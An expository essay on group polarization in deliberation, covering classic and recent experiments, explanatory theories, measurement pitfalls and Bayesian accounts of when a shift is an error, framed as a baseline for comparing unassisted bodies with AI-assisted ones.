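# Group Polarization and Related Errors in Deliberation Without AI, and How Far They Explain a Gap with AI-Assisted Bodies

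## Do groups become more extreme when they talk, and why?

Group polarization is the tendency of a group to move, after discussion, further toward the side it already leaned to. For example, people who mildly favour a tax tend to favour it more strongly after discussing it with others who mildly favour it. The members of a polarizing group usually end up closer to one another than they began, so the name, which suggests a society splitting into two camps, is a little misleading. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1960s. Legal scholars took it up in the late 1990s, because juries, commissions and citizens' assemblies are all used in the hope that discussion improves judgment.

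The effect matters when comparing a group that deliberates with AI advisers to a similar group that deliberates without them. If discussion alone shifts the unassisted group's views, that group is not a fixed baseline, and the advisers may not account for the whole difference between the two groups' conclusions.

### From the risky shift to a general law

James Stoner, then a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came upon the effect in 1961. Stoner asked male graduate students of industrial management how much risk was acceptable in a series of life decisions, first alone and then in groups that had to agree on an answer. Twelve of the thirteen groups moved toward greater risk, and the members' private opinions moved with them (Sunstein 2000, *Deliberative Trouble?*). Other researchers soon repeated the result with groups of men and groups of women and named it the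 risky shift.

Discussion seemed to strengthen whatever lean members already had, rather than always pushing them toward risk as the first results had suggested. Experimenters later found problems on which groups reliably grew more cautious, such as whether a person should marry, or should board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. In Stoner's data, the largest shifts were on items where members had leaned toward risk from the start, while items that began near the middle of the scale hardly moved.

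In a common shift, all groups move the same way whichever side they started on, while in lean amplification each group moves further toward the side it already favored. The cautious items suggest that Stoner's groups were showing lean amplification, which looked like a common shift toward risk because most people leaned toward risk on his questionnaire.

In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended research on the effect beyond decisions about risk. They asked pupils at Parisian lycées for their opinions of President Charles de Gaulle and of American foreign policy. According to *Four studies of communicative, cognitive, and social factors in extremism and polarization* (Turner, 2021), one item stated that American economic aid always serves as political pressure, and pupils answered with a whole number from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). After discussion, the pupils'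 average approval of de Gaulle rose from about 0.9 to about 1.2, and their view of American aid became more critical. Hundreds of experiments followed, on subjects including racial attitudes, punishment and hostility to outsiders.

In *The Law of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (1999) brought the finding into law and political theory, where almost nobody had discussed it. Sunstein claimed that deliberation tends to move groups, and the people in them, toward a more extreme position in the direction they already leaned. He applied this claim to juries, legislatures, regulatory commissions, multimember courts and internet forums, and asked why anyone should trust deliberation if it merely makes a group's existing leaning more extreme.

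However, the psychologist Roger Brown, who ran the experiment for years as a classroom exercise, warned in a 1986 textbook that the experiment does not work with every group and that the effect is not large. Later findings are mixed. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Caluwaerts and colleagues of eighty papers on deliberation and polarization, in which roughly half reported an increase and half a decrease. Those papers define polarization differently, so the split is weak evidence of how often a group moves outward in the sense used here.

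### A measure of the shift

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, give a definition precise enough to compare studies. They place each person's attitude on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and average it within each group before and after discussion. The polarization index is then

P = (average after − average before) × S

where S is +1 if the group began above 0.5 and −1 if it began below. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.7 scores +0.1, and so does a group that moves from 0.4 to 0.3. Movement the other way gives a negative score, which Luskin and colleagues call moderation.

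The index is undefined for a group that starts at exactly 0.5, because neither extreme is nearer. It is always below +0.5, because every other group starts less than half the scale from its nearer extreme, but it can fall almost to −1. A negative score does not always mean that the group became less extreme. For example, a group that moves from 0.6 to 0.1 scores −0.5, although it ends much further from the middle than it began.

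Homogenization, the fall in the spread of views within a group, needs a separate measure because a group can converge on its old average without polarizing. Luskin and colleagues use the standard deviation before discussion minus the standard deviation after. In their data, the correlation between the measures of homogenization and polarization is a modest 0.358. The data come from moderated mini-publics (bodies of citizens, usually chosen by lot, that meet to deliberate on a public question), which used briefing materials and did not routinely polarize.

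On this scale the change in the French pupils' view of de Gaulle comes to about +0.05.

### Boulder and Colorado Springs

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, 2006) reports the best-known test on live political questions. The study divided 63 Colorado citizens into ten like-minded groups, each drawn from either predominantly liberal Boulder or predominantly conservative Colorado Springs. Each group spent 15 minutes discussing each of three topics (global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions) and tried to reach a consensus. Before and after the discussions, participants rated their agreement with one statement per topic from 1 (disagree very strongly) to 10 (agree very strongly).

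Ten groups each discussed three topics, and in 26 of the 30 discussions the group moved further toward the side it had started on. The gap between the two cities grew by more than a third, from 4.59 to 6.24 points, while the median spread within groups fell from 1.17 to 0.69. Boulder's residents became more liberal on all three topics, and those of Colorado Springs became more conservative. Both cities answered the same questions under the same instructions but moved in opposite directions, so this is lean amplification and cannot be a common shift. Two bodies with no adviser of any kind may therefore finish much further apart than they began.

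The size of the movement varied widely. On global warming, the average in Colorado Springs fell from 5.13 to 2.97. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 9 puts these figures on the 0 to 1 scale, at 0.46 and 0.22. The city began just under the midpoint, so the drop counts as positive and the index is about +0.24, nearly half of the largest possible value. Boulder's average on affirmative action rose only from 5.81 to 6.38, which gives about +0.06. Both figures are citywide averages, which can hide differences in how each group leaned, so they are a guide to size but can't replace the index of each group.

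### Juries that award more, and groups that keep less

Groups shift differently when they set a sum of money. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied punitive damages with more than 500 mock juries and over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Jurors gave a private judgment, deliberated, and settled on a verdict. Deliberation raised high ratings of how severe the punishment should be and lowered low ones, which is the usual amplification of a group's initial lean. Dollar awards, however, were systematically higher than the sum the jury's median member had named beforehand. The three researchers call this a severity shift.

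Sunstein gives the example of a jury whose members would privately award a median of $1 million and an average of $1.5 million. One should expect a verdict above the median, perhaps above the average, and possibly as high as the most severe juror's figure. Schkade and colleagues suggest that a larger award is easier to argue for than a smaller one. A dollar scale also has no upper limit. Turner notes that the oil company Exxon funded the study. Exxon had an obvious interest in how juries set damages, but the pattern in the ratings fits what independent researchers had already found.

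The severity shift pushes juries in much the same direction, so it can easily mislead a comparison between juries with and without AI assistance. If unassisted juries all drift upward, assisted juries that stayed at their members' original median would look lenient beside them.

In an experiment reported in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025) found movement toward the middle. They gave each participant ten points worth €0.50 each and asked how many to keep and how many to give to a local refugee organization. People chose alone, then voted in groups of three after up to 15 minutes of anonymous chat, then chose alone again. Some groups were made up of selfish people, some of generous people, and the rest were mixed. In some sessions the median vote decided, and in others the group had to be unanimous or nobody received anything. The group stage had 216 participants.

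Like-minded selfish groups, whose members had privately kept 9.04 points on average, moved toward the middle and voted to keep 7.19. Like-minded generous groups also moved toward the middle, from 2.94 to 3.42, but with only 36 people the change was not statistically significant. When members decided alone again, the selfish kept 8.58 and the generous 2.86, close to where they had started. The decision rule made little difference overall (5.7 points under the median rule, 5.3 under unanimity), perhaps because 29 of the 37 groups under the median rule voted unanimously. The rule mattered only among like-minded selfish groups, which voted to keep 6.8 points under unanimity and 7.6 under the median rule.

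| Group and topic | Before | After | Scale | Index | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parisian pupils on de Gaulle | 0.9 | 1.2 | −3 to 3 | +0.05 | Turner |
| Colorado Springs on global warming | 5.13 | 2.97 | 1 to 10 | +0.24 | Sunstein and colleagues |
| Boulder on affirmative action | 5.81 | 6.38 | 1 to 10 | +0.06 | Sunstein and colleagues |
| Selfish groups, group vote | 9.04 | 7.19 | 0 to 10 | −0.19 | Jachimowicz and Puppe |
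| Selfish groups, later private choice | 9.04 | 8.58 | 0 to 10 | −0.05 | Jachimowicz and Puppe |
| Generous groups, group vote | 2.94 | 3.42 | 0 to 10 | −0.05 | Jachimowicz and Puppe |
| Generous groups, later private choice | 2.94 | 2.86 | 0 to 10 | +0.01 | Jachimowicz and Puppe |

Some features of the design favoured this outcome. People who already keep nine points out of ten can become more selfish by only one point but less selfish by nine. Participants did not know that their group was like-minded. Jachimowicz and Puppe had also set the fair share at five points in advance, but after seeing the first private choices they changed it to six, the sample's median, and relabelled people and groups to match. The 48 members of selfish groups sat in only 16 groups, and votes within each group depended on one another. A later preprint, *Deliberation and Polarization*, has the same design and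 number of participants, so it probably reports the same experiment rather than a replication. Still, a drop of nearly two points in groups that should polarize in theory is hard to reconcile with a law of group polarization. Finnish experiments with like-minded groups discussing immigration are further evidence against such a law.

### How talk could push a group outward

Persuasive arguments theory starts from what members happen to know. Nobody carries every argument on a question, and people who lean one way tend to know more arguments for that side. Suppose five members each know three arguments for a proposal and one against. They all know the same objection, and they share one of the supporting arguments, but each brings two more that the others have not heard. Before the discussion each member weighs three arguments against one. Afterwards each can weigh eleven against one. Everyone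 has good reason to grow more confident, although nobody has learned anything about the other side. (Whether such a shift counts as a mistake is a separate matter, since responding to new arguments is what a rational person should do.)

Several findings fit the explanation that people shift because of the arguments they hear. Groups of six with three people from each of two opposed extremes move toward the centre, as expected if members hear both sides' arguments. In a study that Sunstein cites, such groups moved most on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level the town of Sodom lies, and least on capital punishment, where people have already heard most of the arguments. Listeners also discount arguments they think are insincere.

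The theory assumes that an argument must be new to the listener to have an effect, but recent evidence casts some doubt on this. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements from 116 online discussion groups at a 2021 event with American colleges. The more support members voiced for a proposal, the further their group moved toward it. This link was stronger when speakers gave reasons and examples, but not when they made new points. The coding measured whether a point was new to the conversation, not whether it was new to each listener, and the study was observational. Still, the results suggest that a well-supported argument can move people even when somebody has already made it.

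Social comparison is a different explanation. Most people want to see themselves, and want others to see them, as having somewhat more than the average amount of an admired quality, such as boldness or fairness. They can only guess what the average is until the group talks. When those who thought themselves daring discover that others are just as daring, they take a more extreme position to get back above the average, which shifts the group's average in the same direction.

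On this account, people shift once they know where others stand, even if they hear no arguments, so experimenters can test it by letting people see one another's positions without talking. Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt did this in 1967 and found a substantial shift, about half the size of the one discussion produced. In blackjack, players took more risk after merely seeing other group members' bets. These results do not settle whether the account is right, because other people's positions are also evidence. Someone who learns that four sensible colleagues favour a risk may infer that it is worth taking, without thinking about how this looks to them. Turner also objects that the theory never explains how people work out the norm they are trying to beat, if it is something other than the average.

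Social comparison helps explain the refugee donations. It moves people toward whatever answer the group admires, which need not be extreme. A group that admires a bold answer becomes more extreme, but if the admired answer is an even split, selfish people will move toward the middle. Fairness was the most common argument in the chats that Jachimowicz and Puppe analysed. They take the return to selfishness in private as evidence against persuasion, because if the arguments had changed anyone's mind, the later private choices should have followed the votes.

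A third family of explanations is based on group identity. People who think of themselves as members of a group move toward its most typical position, which depends on where outsiders stand. In one version, self-categorization theory, the most typical member is the one with the highest ratio of average distance from outsiders to average distance from fellow members. When a rival group is close by, the most typical position shifts away from it. For example, three members might be at 6, 7 and 8 on a ten-point scale. If the outsiders are at 2, the ratios are about 2.7, 5 and 4, so the member at 7 is the most typical. If the outsiders are at 5.5, the ratios are about 0.3, 1.5 and 1.7, so the member at 8 is the most typical and the others move toward that position.

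The strongest support comes from an experiment in which people listened to tape recordings of a discussion. Some were told that the speakers belonged to a group they were about to join, others that the speakers were outsiders. Listeners who thought the speakers were from their own group moved further in the direction they already leaned, while those who thought they were outsiders tended to move away from it. Arguments alone cannot explain this result, because it depended on who the listeners thought was speaking. The experiment does not show that people compute such ratios in their heads, and Turner doubts that any experiment could. The finding may also help explain why the results differed between Colorado, where each group came from a city with a known political leaning, and the German laboratory, where three strangers chatted without names.

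Agreement also makes people more confident. People asked for an opinion on their own often state it cautiously for fear of seeming extreme, then drop that caution when they find that others agree. Chip Heath and Rich Gonzalez found in 1995 that interacting with others made people more confident in their decisions without making the decisions better. In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often people voiced their attitudes. Two studies supported the idea that repeating one's own view accounts for at least part of the shift toward more extreme attitudes.

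Confidence can work in another way, if people with extreme views hold them more firmly from the outset. Turner and Smaldino (2020), in *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization*, build a simulation on this assumption alone. Opinions run from −1 to +1, people with similar views draw closer, and each person's movement shrinks in proportion to how extreme that person already is. If someone at 0.2 talks with someone at 0.8, each is pulled 0.12 toward the other, but the moderate moves four fifths of that distance and the extremist one fifth. After one round they stand at about 0.30 and 0.78, and their average has risen from 0.50 to 0.54. The group polarizes because the moderate moves further than the extremist, even though neither ends up more extreme than the extremist was at the start. The simulation shows that this process could produce group polarization, but by Turner's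 own account, nobody has yet tested the link directly in polarization experiments.

Finally, a group's decision can be more extreme than its members' views even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60% of a population favour an option, and groups of five random members decide by majority vote. The option has a 68% chance of winning in each group, and a 73% chance if the groups have nine members. Majority voting exaggerates the population's lean, and does so more in larger groups. Someone who compared the decisions of many such groups with a survey of individuals would see a difference that looks like the effect of persuasion.

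Researchers can address this by asking people privately afterwards. A rule for combining votes can change the group's decision, an effect some researchers call a choice shift, but it cannot change what members write down alone. Stoner's students had also shifted in private, so the rule does not fully explain their shift. In the refugee experiment, the votes moved but the private choices went back, as one would expect if the group changed little beyond what people were willing to vote for.

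The need to agree during a discussion can also make a group more extreme. *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (2017) proposes that differences seem smaller toward the extreme end of a scale, so the more extreme members agree more easily. For example, if three members start at 1, 2 and 3, and those at 2 and 3 feel closer to each other than those at 1 and 2 do, the members at 2 and 3 form a majority at 2.5. The member at 1 then gives in, and the group settles above its starting average of 2. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) applies the theory to groups deciding on a wager. Groups that sided with the favourite polarized, while groups that sided with the underdog polarized much less or not at all. According to the theory, moderate and extreme majorities were about equally likely in the underdog groups, so their effects cancelled out. A one-sided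 stock of arguments would explain the same result only if the arguments happened to be more one-sided for favourites than for underdogs.

Some evidence suggests that reaching agreement itself contributes to polarization. *Effect of Group Means on the Probability of Consensus* (2014) compared 65 groups of nurses, students and homemakers. Groups that reached consensus polarized, while those that failed to agree became more moderate, even though their members had started close together. The groups weren't assigned to reach consensus or not, so consensus may be a symptom rather than a cause. Still, the finding is consistent with the Colorado results, where groups were trying to agree.

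These explanations are compatible, and no single one accounts for all the results. Exposure to others' positions without discussion produces about half the usual shift, so arguments cannot explain all of it. Changing only the speaker's group changes the direction of the shift, so arguments and positions together are not a full explanation either. A voting rule alone cannot explain the lasting private shifts in Stoner's study.

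### Does the measurement hold up?

The most serious objection is that much of the effect may not be real. Turner points out that almost all of these studies ask for answers on a scale with a top and a bottom. Someone whose opinion lies far beyond the end of the scale has to pick the last option, and may become much more moderate without changing that answer. When moderates become more extreme, however, their answers change right away. So the recorded average can become more extreme even if the group merely converges on its own true average.

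In the worked example, the French pupils' true opinions of de Gaulle average 1.2 both before and after discussion, and only the spread changes, with the standard deviation falling from 2.5 to 1.09. About 30% of opinions lie above 2.5 before the discussion and are recorded as 3, compared with about 12% afterwards. The recorded average still rises from 0.9 to 1.2, the same shift as in the published data. Turner searched ten influential studies for solutions like this, in which the true average stays fixed, and found one for 55 of 60 reported shifts, including five of the six in Colorado.

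This worst case shows that the published averages do not rule out plain convergence, but Turner did not have the original data to show that convergence occurred. The explanation also fits some shifts better than others. For Colorado Springs on global warming, a hidden average near 3 would have had to produce a recorded average of 5.13 before the discussion. That could happen only if the great majority of answers were at the two ends of the scale, and the median spread within groups, 1.17 points, gives no sign of that. Smaller shifts, such as Boulder's +0.06 on affirmative action, are much easier to explain this way.

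Regression to the mean has the opposite effect, making groups look more moderate the second time they are surveyed. Any single answer is partly chance, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. Goyal and colleagues observed this in two large online deliberations in 2022 and 2023, where control groups answered the same survey twice with no briefing or discussion. The spread of the control groups' answers consistently shrank, so some of the narrowing within the Colorado groups might also have come from being asked twice. Regression to the mean also makes polarization harder to detect. A group whose true average is 0.5 may score 0.55 by luck and 0.5 the next time, or 0.45 and then 0.5, and in both cases the index records a moderation of 0.05 that never took place.

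In the refugee experiment, the second private choice gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The selfish participants' private choices fell from 9.04 to 8.58, which leaves about three quarters of the drop in the group vote unexplained.

Averages also don't show who moved. Goyal and colleagues compare the order in which people rank on a question before and after discussion. The order stays the same if everyone moves the same distance in one direction, but changes if some supporters become sceptics and some sceptics become supporters. Discussion changed the order more than a repeat survey did on 97% of questions in the 2022 event and 93% in the 2023 event. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that members simply move together toward a group norm, at least in events with balanced materials and a structured agenda. Nobody appears to have run the same check on the classic experiments.

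The result also depends heavily on the choice of question. "Extreme" here means near the end of the researchers' scale, and a group can polarize on one wording and not on another. The Colorado study used a single statement for each topic. Moscovici and Zavalloni pooled 11 statements about de Gaulle and 12 about American policy, which reduces the effect of any one statement's wording but hides any statement on which opinion moved in the opposite direction.

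The same ten groups held all 30 Colorado discussions, and a talkative member could have swayed a group on all three topics. The number of independent observations is therefore closer to ten than to 30, and for claims about liberals and conservatives in general there are only two cities. Chance would produce 26 or more outward shifts about three times in 100,000, but only if all 30 discussions were independent. Turner finds that researchers throughout the older literature also ignored group membership, pooling individuals as if they were independent. This usually leads to too much confidence in the size of an effect.

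Most of the early experiments used questions on which nobody had anything to lose, such as imaginary dilemmas, the elevation of Sodom and, in one case, how far a light had moved in a dark room. Opinions on such questions are easy to shift. On Sunstein's reading of the evidence, people who have thought about an issue for years tend to keep their views, so laboratory figures probably overstate how much discussion changes settled political views. The Colorado experiment is an exception, since global warming was already a familiar controversy and opinions still moved by more than two points out of nine after 15 minutes of discussion. But the Colorado groups decided nothing that anyone would have to live with, and the refugee experiment, which used real money, put at most five euros per person at stake.

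## When is a more extreme conclusion an error?

A group that becomes more extreme has not necessarily made a mistake. The polarization index does not show whether the group had good reason to move, and Sunstein notes that the experiments in general apply no standard of what people ought to think.

An unassisted body is a group, or a set of groups, that deliberates without AI. To attribute a gap between its conclusion and that of a comparable AI-assisted body to polarization, one has to show that discussion made the unassisted body's position more extreme, that what its members learned did not justify the change, and that the change left its conclusion further from the right one. Evidence of polarization establishes only the first of these.

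### Five members at 60%

Suppose a committee of five must decide whether a well is contaminated. Each member starts from even odds and privately runs a separate test. The test comes out positive 60% of the time if the well is contaminated and 40% of the time if it is clean, so a positive result multiplies the odds of contamination by 1.5. All five tests are positive. Before the meeting, each member's odds are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. Once they compare results, the odds are 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6 to 1, and the committee should be 88% confident that the well is contaminated.

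The index for this shift is +0.28, which is larger than the index for Colorado Springs on global warming, but nobody on the committee has made an error. If the committee had stayed at 60%, it would have ignored four of its five tests.

In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, the philosophers Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) defend a family of rules for learning from other people's degrees of confidence. The simplest rule multiplies the odds, as the committee did. Its most surprising property, which they call synergy, is that people's opinions can support one another, so that the group should be more confident than any member was.

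The same thing happens with estimates of a quantity. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) considers people who each receive a noisy signal of an unknown number. Their starting guess is 0, and because a single signal is unreliable, each person moves only a fifth of the way from 0 toward it. With signals of 0, 1 and 2, their private estimates are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Three signals together are more reliable than one, so if the people pool them, they should move further toward the average signal of 1. Their best estimate is then about 0.43, which is more extreme than anyone's private estimate.

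Suppose instead that the committee ran only one test, and all five members read the same report of it. Each is still right to be 60% confident. The meeting adds no new evidence, so they should still be 60% confident afterwards. A committee that reaches 88% has counted one piece of evidence five times. Similarly, two people who each think a fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six should not multiply their odds and conclude that the chance is one in 26.

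Both committees would give the same answers to a questionnaire, five of 60% before the meeting and five of 88% after it. We can tell which committee made the mistake only from a record of where the members got their information.

Members often don't know whether their sources overlap. Suppose five members all report the same result, and they think it equally likely that there were five tests or just one. They should be about 62% confident in the result. Halfway between 60%, the figure for one test, and 88%, the figure for five, would be much too high. Five separate tests would all agree only about 9% of the time, while five readers of one report always agree, so unanimity is a strong sign that there was only one test.

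Agreement can also mislead when a group's members are chosen because they agree. Suppose an organizer picks five people from a large town because their tests of the well were positive. Their agreement adds no evidence, since such people would be easy to find even if the well were clean. Each member should stay at 60%, even though the five tests were separate. The same problem affects any group that researchers assemble to be like-minded, as in Colorado.

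### Learners who overlook where opinions come from

Glaeser and Sunstein argue that real groups usually resemble the committee that overcounted. They model group members as "Credulous Bayesians", who revise their beliefs according to the rules of probability but treat what they hear as more independent and less biased than it is. Credulous Bayesians allow too little for shared sources, unrepresentative groups, and people who say what the group wants to hear or try to mislead it.

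In the model, each signal's error has a part that all members share and a part that is personal. Members underestimate the shared part, and the more they underestimate it, the more extreme, less accurate and more overconfident they become. Larger groups can do worse than smaller ones. The table uses the values from the three-signal example and takes the worst case, in which all members have the same signal but treat their signals as independent. The figures are average squared errors, so lower is better.

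| Group size | Separate signals | One shared signal, treated as separate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

Someone with no signal who guessed 0 would have an error of 0.25, so three credulous members who share a signal do worse than that. They believe their error is 0.14, which would be true if their signals were separate.

Mixing the group helps credulous members most. If each half of the ten-member group has a different signal, credulous members' error drops from 0.53 to 0.28. Members who understood the overlap would improve only from 0.20 to 0.17, because they already accounted for it.

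Glaeser and Sunstein's main evidence that the model describes real discussions is the Colorado experiment. They argue that the discussions there could have added very little, because people in the same city had lived with much the same influences and the public had already argued at length about affirmative action and same-sex unions. They infer this from the participants' circumstances rather than from a count of the arguments people made. Someone who has lived through a public controversy may still have missed many of the arguments, and 15 minutes of discussion with neighbours could supply a few.

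They also cite Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people matched the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors give the same wrong answer. Over twelve questions, at least 70% of participants went along with the group at least once. This shows how strongly people respond to unanimous opinion, but participants answered in front of the others, and some may have gone along without believing what they said. Private shifts after discussion are therefore better evidence of credulity.

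Glaeser and Sunstein consider credulity often reasonable. Most of what people hear in a day, such as whether it is raining, comes from well-meaning speakers with real information, and constant suspicion would be exhausting. People may give others' opinions about the right weight on average but fail to lower it when everyone in a group has read the same report.

### Can reasonable people polarize?

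Other economists and philosophers have tried to explain polarization without assuming that people reason badly. The example of the committee with five tests already does this for a single meeting. It is harder to explain how views can keep moving apart, or move in a direction people can predict.

In *Learning from Shared News*, Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti (2022) model people who receive equally good first-hand information and pass some of it on to friends. Some friends share selectively. Everyone knows this and updates by Bayes' rule, but beliefs can still diverge if the information is poor enough and people misjudge, even slightly, how their friends choose what to share.

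Selective sharing can make a partly justified shift too large. Suppose each member of the committee holds three separate pieces of evidence of equal strength, two for contamination and one against, and so is again 60% confident. If they share everything, they should reach 88%. If everyone mentions only the evidence for contamination, and listeners assume the others have no other evidence, each member ends at about 97%. The group was right to become more confident, so only the excess over 88% counts against the unassisted body. The members in Bowen and colleagues' model follow Bayes' rule throughout but start from a false belief about their friends, so their conclusions can be wrong for much the same reason as those of the committee that counted one report five times.

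The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks that most such models miss the puzzling fact about polarization, that people can often predict their own shifts. On the standard view, a rational person's confidence today must equal the average of the levels of confidence they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is, so anyone who can foresee a rise should already be more confident. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 70% of the time. Confidence that the coin is fair starts at 50%. After one toss, it falls to 41.7% if the coin lands heads, which has a probability of 60%, and rises to 62.5% if it lands tails. The weighted average of these is still 50%.

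The committee with five tests obeys this rule. A member with a positive test should give only a 52% chance that the next member's test is also positive, and should expect to be 60% confident, on average, after hearing the result. A researcher who has read all five questionnaires can predict the shift, but no member can. People who knowingly join a like-minded group are in a different position. A mild liberal in Boulder who had heard of group polarization could have predicted becoming more liberal, which violates the standard rule.

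In *Rational Polarization* (2023), Dorst replies that the standard rule fails when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that people can't be sure how confident it should make them. He begins with word puzzles, in which people judge whether any word fits a string of letters with gaps. People who find a word know that the answer is yes, but those who find none can't tell whether there is no word or they missed it, so they should lower their confidence only a little.

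Searching a study for flaws works the same way. In one of Dorst's models, a study has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and a reader has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. Readers who find a flaw are certain the study is flawed. Those who miss a flaw are 67% confident that there is one, and those whose study has no flaw are 33% confident. On average, confidence that the study is flawed rises from 50% to 58%, so readers who examine only the studies they dislike can expect to grow more sceptical of them.

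The dispute is over how confident readers who find no flaw should be that one exists. A standard Bayesian would put them all at 33%, and the average across all readers would stay at 50%. Dorst holds that those who missed a flaw may have better reason for suspicion than those who had none to find, even though they can't be sure that they do. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, an online reply, defends the standard rule.

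Dorst extends the idea to group discussion. Sound arguments are often easier to recognize as sound than bad arguments are to recognize as bad, so people who hear arguments from one side can expect to move toward it. In one example, hearing a single argument raises a person's confidence in its conclusion from 50% to 53% on average. If people always found the flaws in bad arguments, this predictable movement would disappear.

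This does not excuse the committee that counted one report five times, at least if its members knew it was one report, because their evidence was not ambiguous. Dorst calls the model of group discussion speculative and says his results do not show that real polarization is rational. He also accepts that a long series of reasonable steps can lead away from the truth. At each step, examining the study that challenges one's view may be the best way to become more accurate, but someone choosing one policy to follow for life would expect to do better by examining both sides equally.

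Members can therefore be blameless and still reach a wrong conclusion together. In *The Reductive Virtue/Vice Model*, Broncano-Berrocal and Carter reject the model in their title, which holds that a group polarizes well or badly according to whether most of its members show intellectual virtues or vices. Two of their three reasons are what they call the problem of individual blamelessness and the problem of Mandevillian intelligence. The second is named after Bernard Mandeville, who argued that private vices can produce public benefits. Similarly, stubborn members might help a group by continuing to press an unpopular argument. In their book *The Philosophy of Group Polarization*, they conclude that group polarization is a vice of the group itself.

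That conclusion fits the committee that read one report, if its members could not have known that they shared a source, but not the committee with five tests, whose procedure worked as it should. In explaining a gap, whether the unassisted body's conclusion was wrong matters more than whether its members were to blame.

### Questions with no answer key

Someone can eventually find out whether a well is contaminated, but many questions that citizens deliberate on depend on values, and nobody can look up the answer. For these, Luskin and colleagues propose a standard they call the full-consideration attitude: the attitude a person would hold after unlimited information and reflection. They take this to be the attitude that best fits the person's own values and interests, so two people can have different ones. They define the appropriateness of an attitude as

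α = 1 − |A − A*|

where A is the person's present attitude on the 0 to 1 scale and A* is the full-consideration attitude.

Suppose a discussion moves someone from 0.6 to 0.8. Appropriateness rises from 0.7 to 0.9 if A* is 0.9, but falls from 0.9 to 0.7 if A* is 0.5. A group of such people would have an index of +0.2 in either case.

Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody ever knows A*, the full-consideration attitude. No one has unlimited information or time, and people who have thought longer about a question still cannot be certain that more thought would not change their minds. Estimating A* is also difficult, although political scientists have simulated how people would vote if they were fully informed. Researchers who compare well-informed people with less-informed people who otherwise seem similar, for example, have to assume that nothing else separates the two groups. If the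 order in which people hear the arguments affects their conclusions, there may not be a single A* to find.

Still, one partial sign that a group has gone wrong is that its view does not respond to new facts. If the five committee members who read the same report learn that the laboratory mixed up its samples, they should all return to 50%. If the committee instead had five separate tests and one proved invalid, it should drop from 88% to about 84%. A group that stays at 88% in either case is no longer relying on its evidence. This sign is harder to interpret on questions of value. People who oppose the death penalty on principle need not change their minds when they learn that it deters crime, but people who opposed it because they thought it did not deter crime should at least reconsider.

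Another sign of error is that the conclusion depends on who is in the group. Glaeser and Sunstein cite an experiment that asked whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Among people who answered alone, 19% agreed that it may, compared with 58% of those who faced four others who all agreed. The considerations for and against free speech were the same for everyone, so the 39-point difference suggests that many people were swayed by the others' agreement. However, groups can legitimately reach different conclusions when they have different evidence. A committee with three positive and two negative tests should end up 60% confident, while one with five positive tests should end up 88% confident. Neither committee has reasoned badly, although each would do better with the other's results.

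Opposite shifts among groups with the same evidence are another warning sign of error. When two groups that already disagree on a factual question move further apart, at least one has moved away from the truth, and both have if the truth lies between them. The inference is weaker for values. Boulder and Colorado Springs moved apart on same-sex unions, but their residents may have held different values, and each city could have moved closer to the attitudes its residents would hold after full consideration. Glaeser and Sunstein say only that opposite shifts are unlikely to both be desirable.

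It can also be hard to establish that two groups have the same evidence. In a 1979 experiment, people on opposite sides of an issue read the same research and became more extreme in opposite directions. Dorst suggests that each side examined the unwelcome study more closely and found real flaws in it, so the two sides ended up with different evidence. He cites findings that telling people to be unbiased does not prevent the effect, but getting them to examine both sides equally does. A comparison of two groups could therefore check whether equal scrutiny removes most of the difference between them. If it does, uneven scrutiny probably caused the difference.

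Luskin and colleagues also argue that routine polarization across many groups would suggest poor discussion. They distinguish social dynamics, such as the wish for approval, from an honest weighing of the merits. Social dynamics should make groups polarize more often than not. Honest weighing should correct whatever distorted people's views beforehand. Since those distortions make some views more extreme and others less so, correcting them should produce polarization about half the time.

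This test depends on the outward and inward distortions being about equally strong, which Luskin and colleagues call the safest guess. On a topic few people have thought about, careful weighing could make nearly every group more extreme. An even split does not prove that a discussion was good, because groups that drifted at random would also polarize about half the time.

### When moderation is the mistake

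According to Luskin and colleagues, people who hear mainly from their own side can come to hold more extreme views than full consideration would support. A good discussion would then make them more moderate. But many other people are near the middle because they know little about the question or have paid it little attention. They answer 0.5 because they have never thought about it, not because they have weighed the two sides and found them equal. As they learn more, they should move away from the middle, and a discussion that keeps them there has failed.

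Suppose an assisted and an unassisted body both begin with an average of 0.55. The unassisted body moves to 0.7 and the assisted body to 0.5, leaving a gap of 0.2. If the average full-consideration attitude is 0.8, the unassisted body is closer to it, even though it polarized. If the average is 0.4, the assisted body is closer. The size of the gap and the two indices are the same in both cases.

Likewise, in the well example, an adviser who encouraged every committee to settle on its members' average opinion would keep all three at 60% and appear to have eliminated group polarization. That figure is right for the committee with one report and for the five people chosen because they agreed, but it is 28 points too low for the committee with five separate tests.

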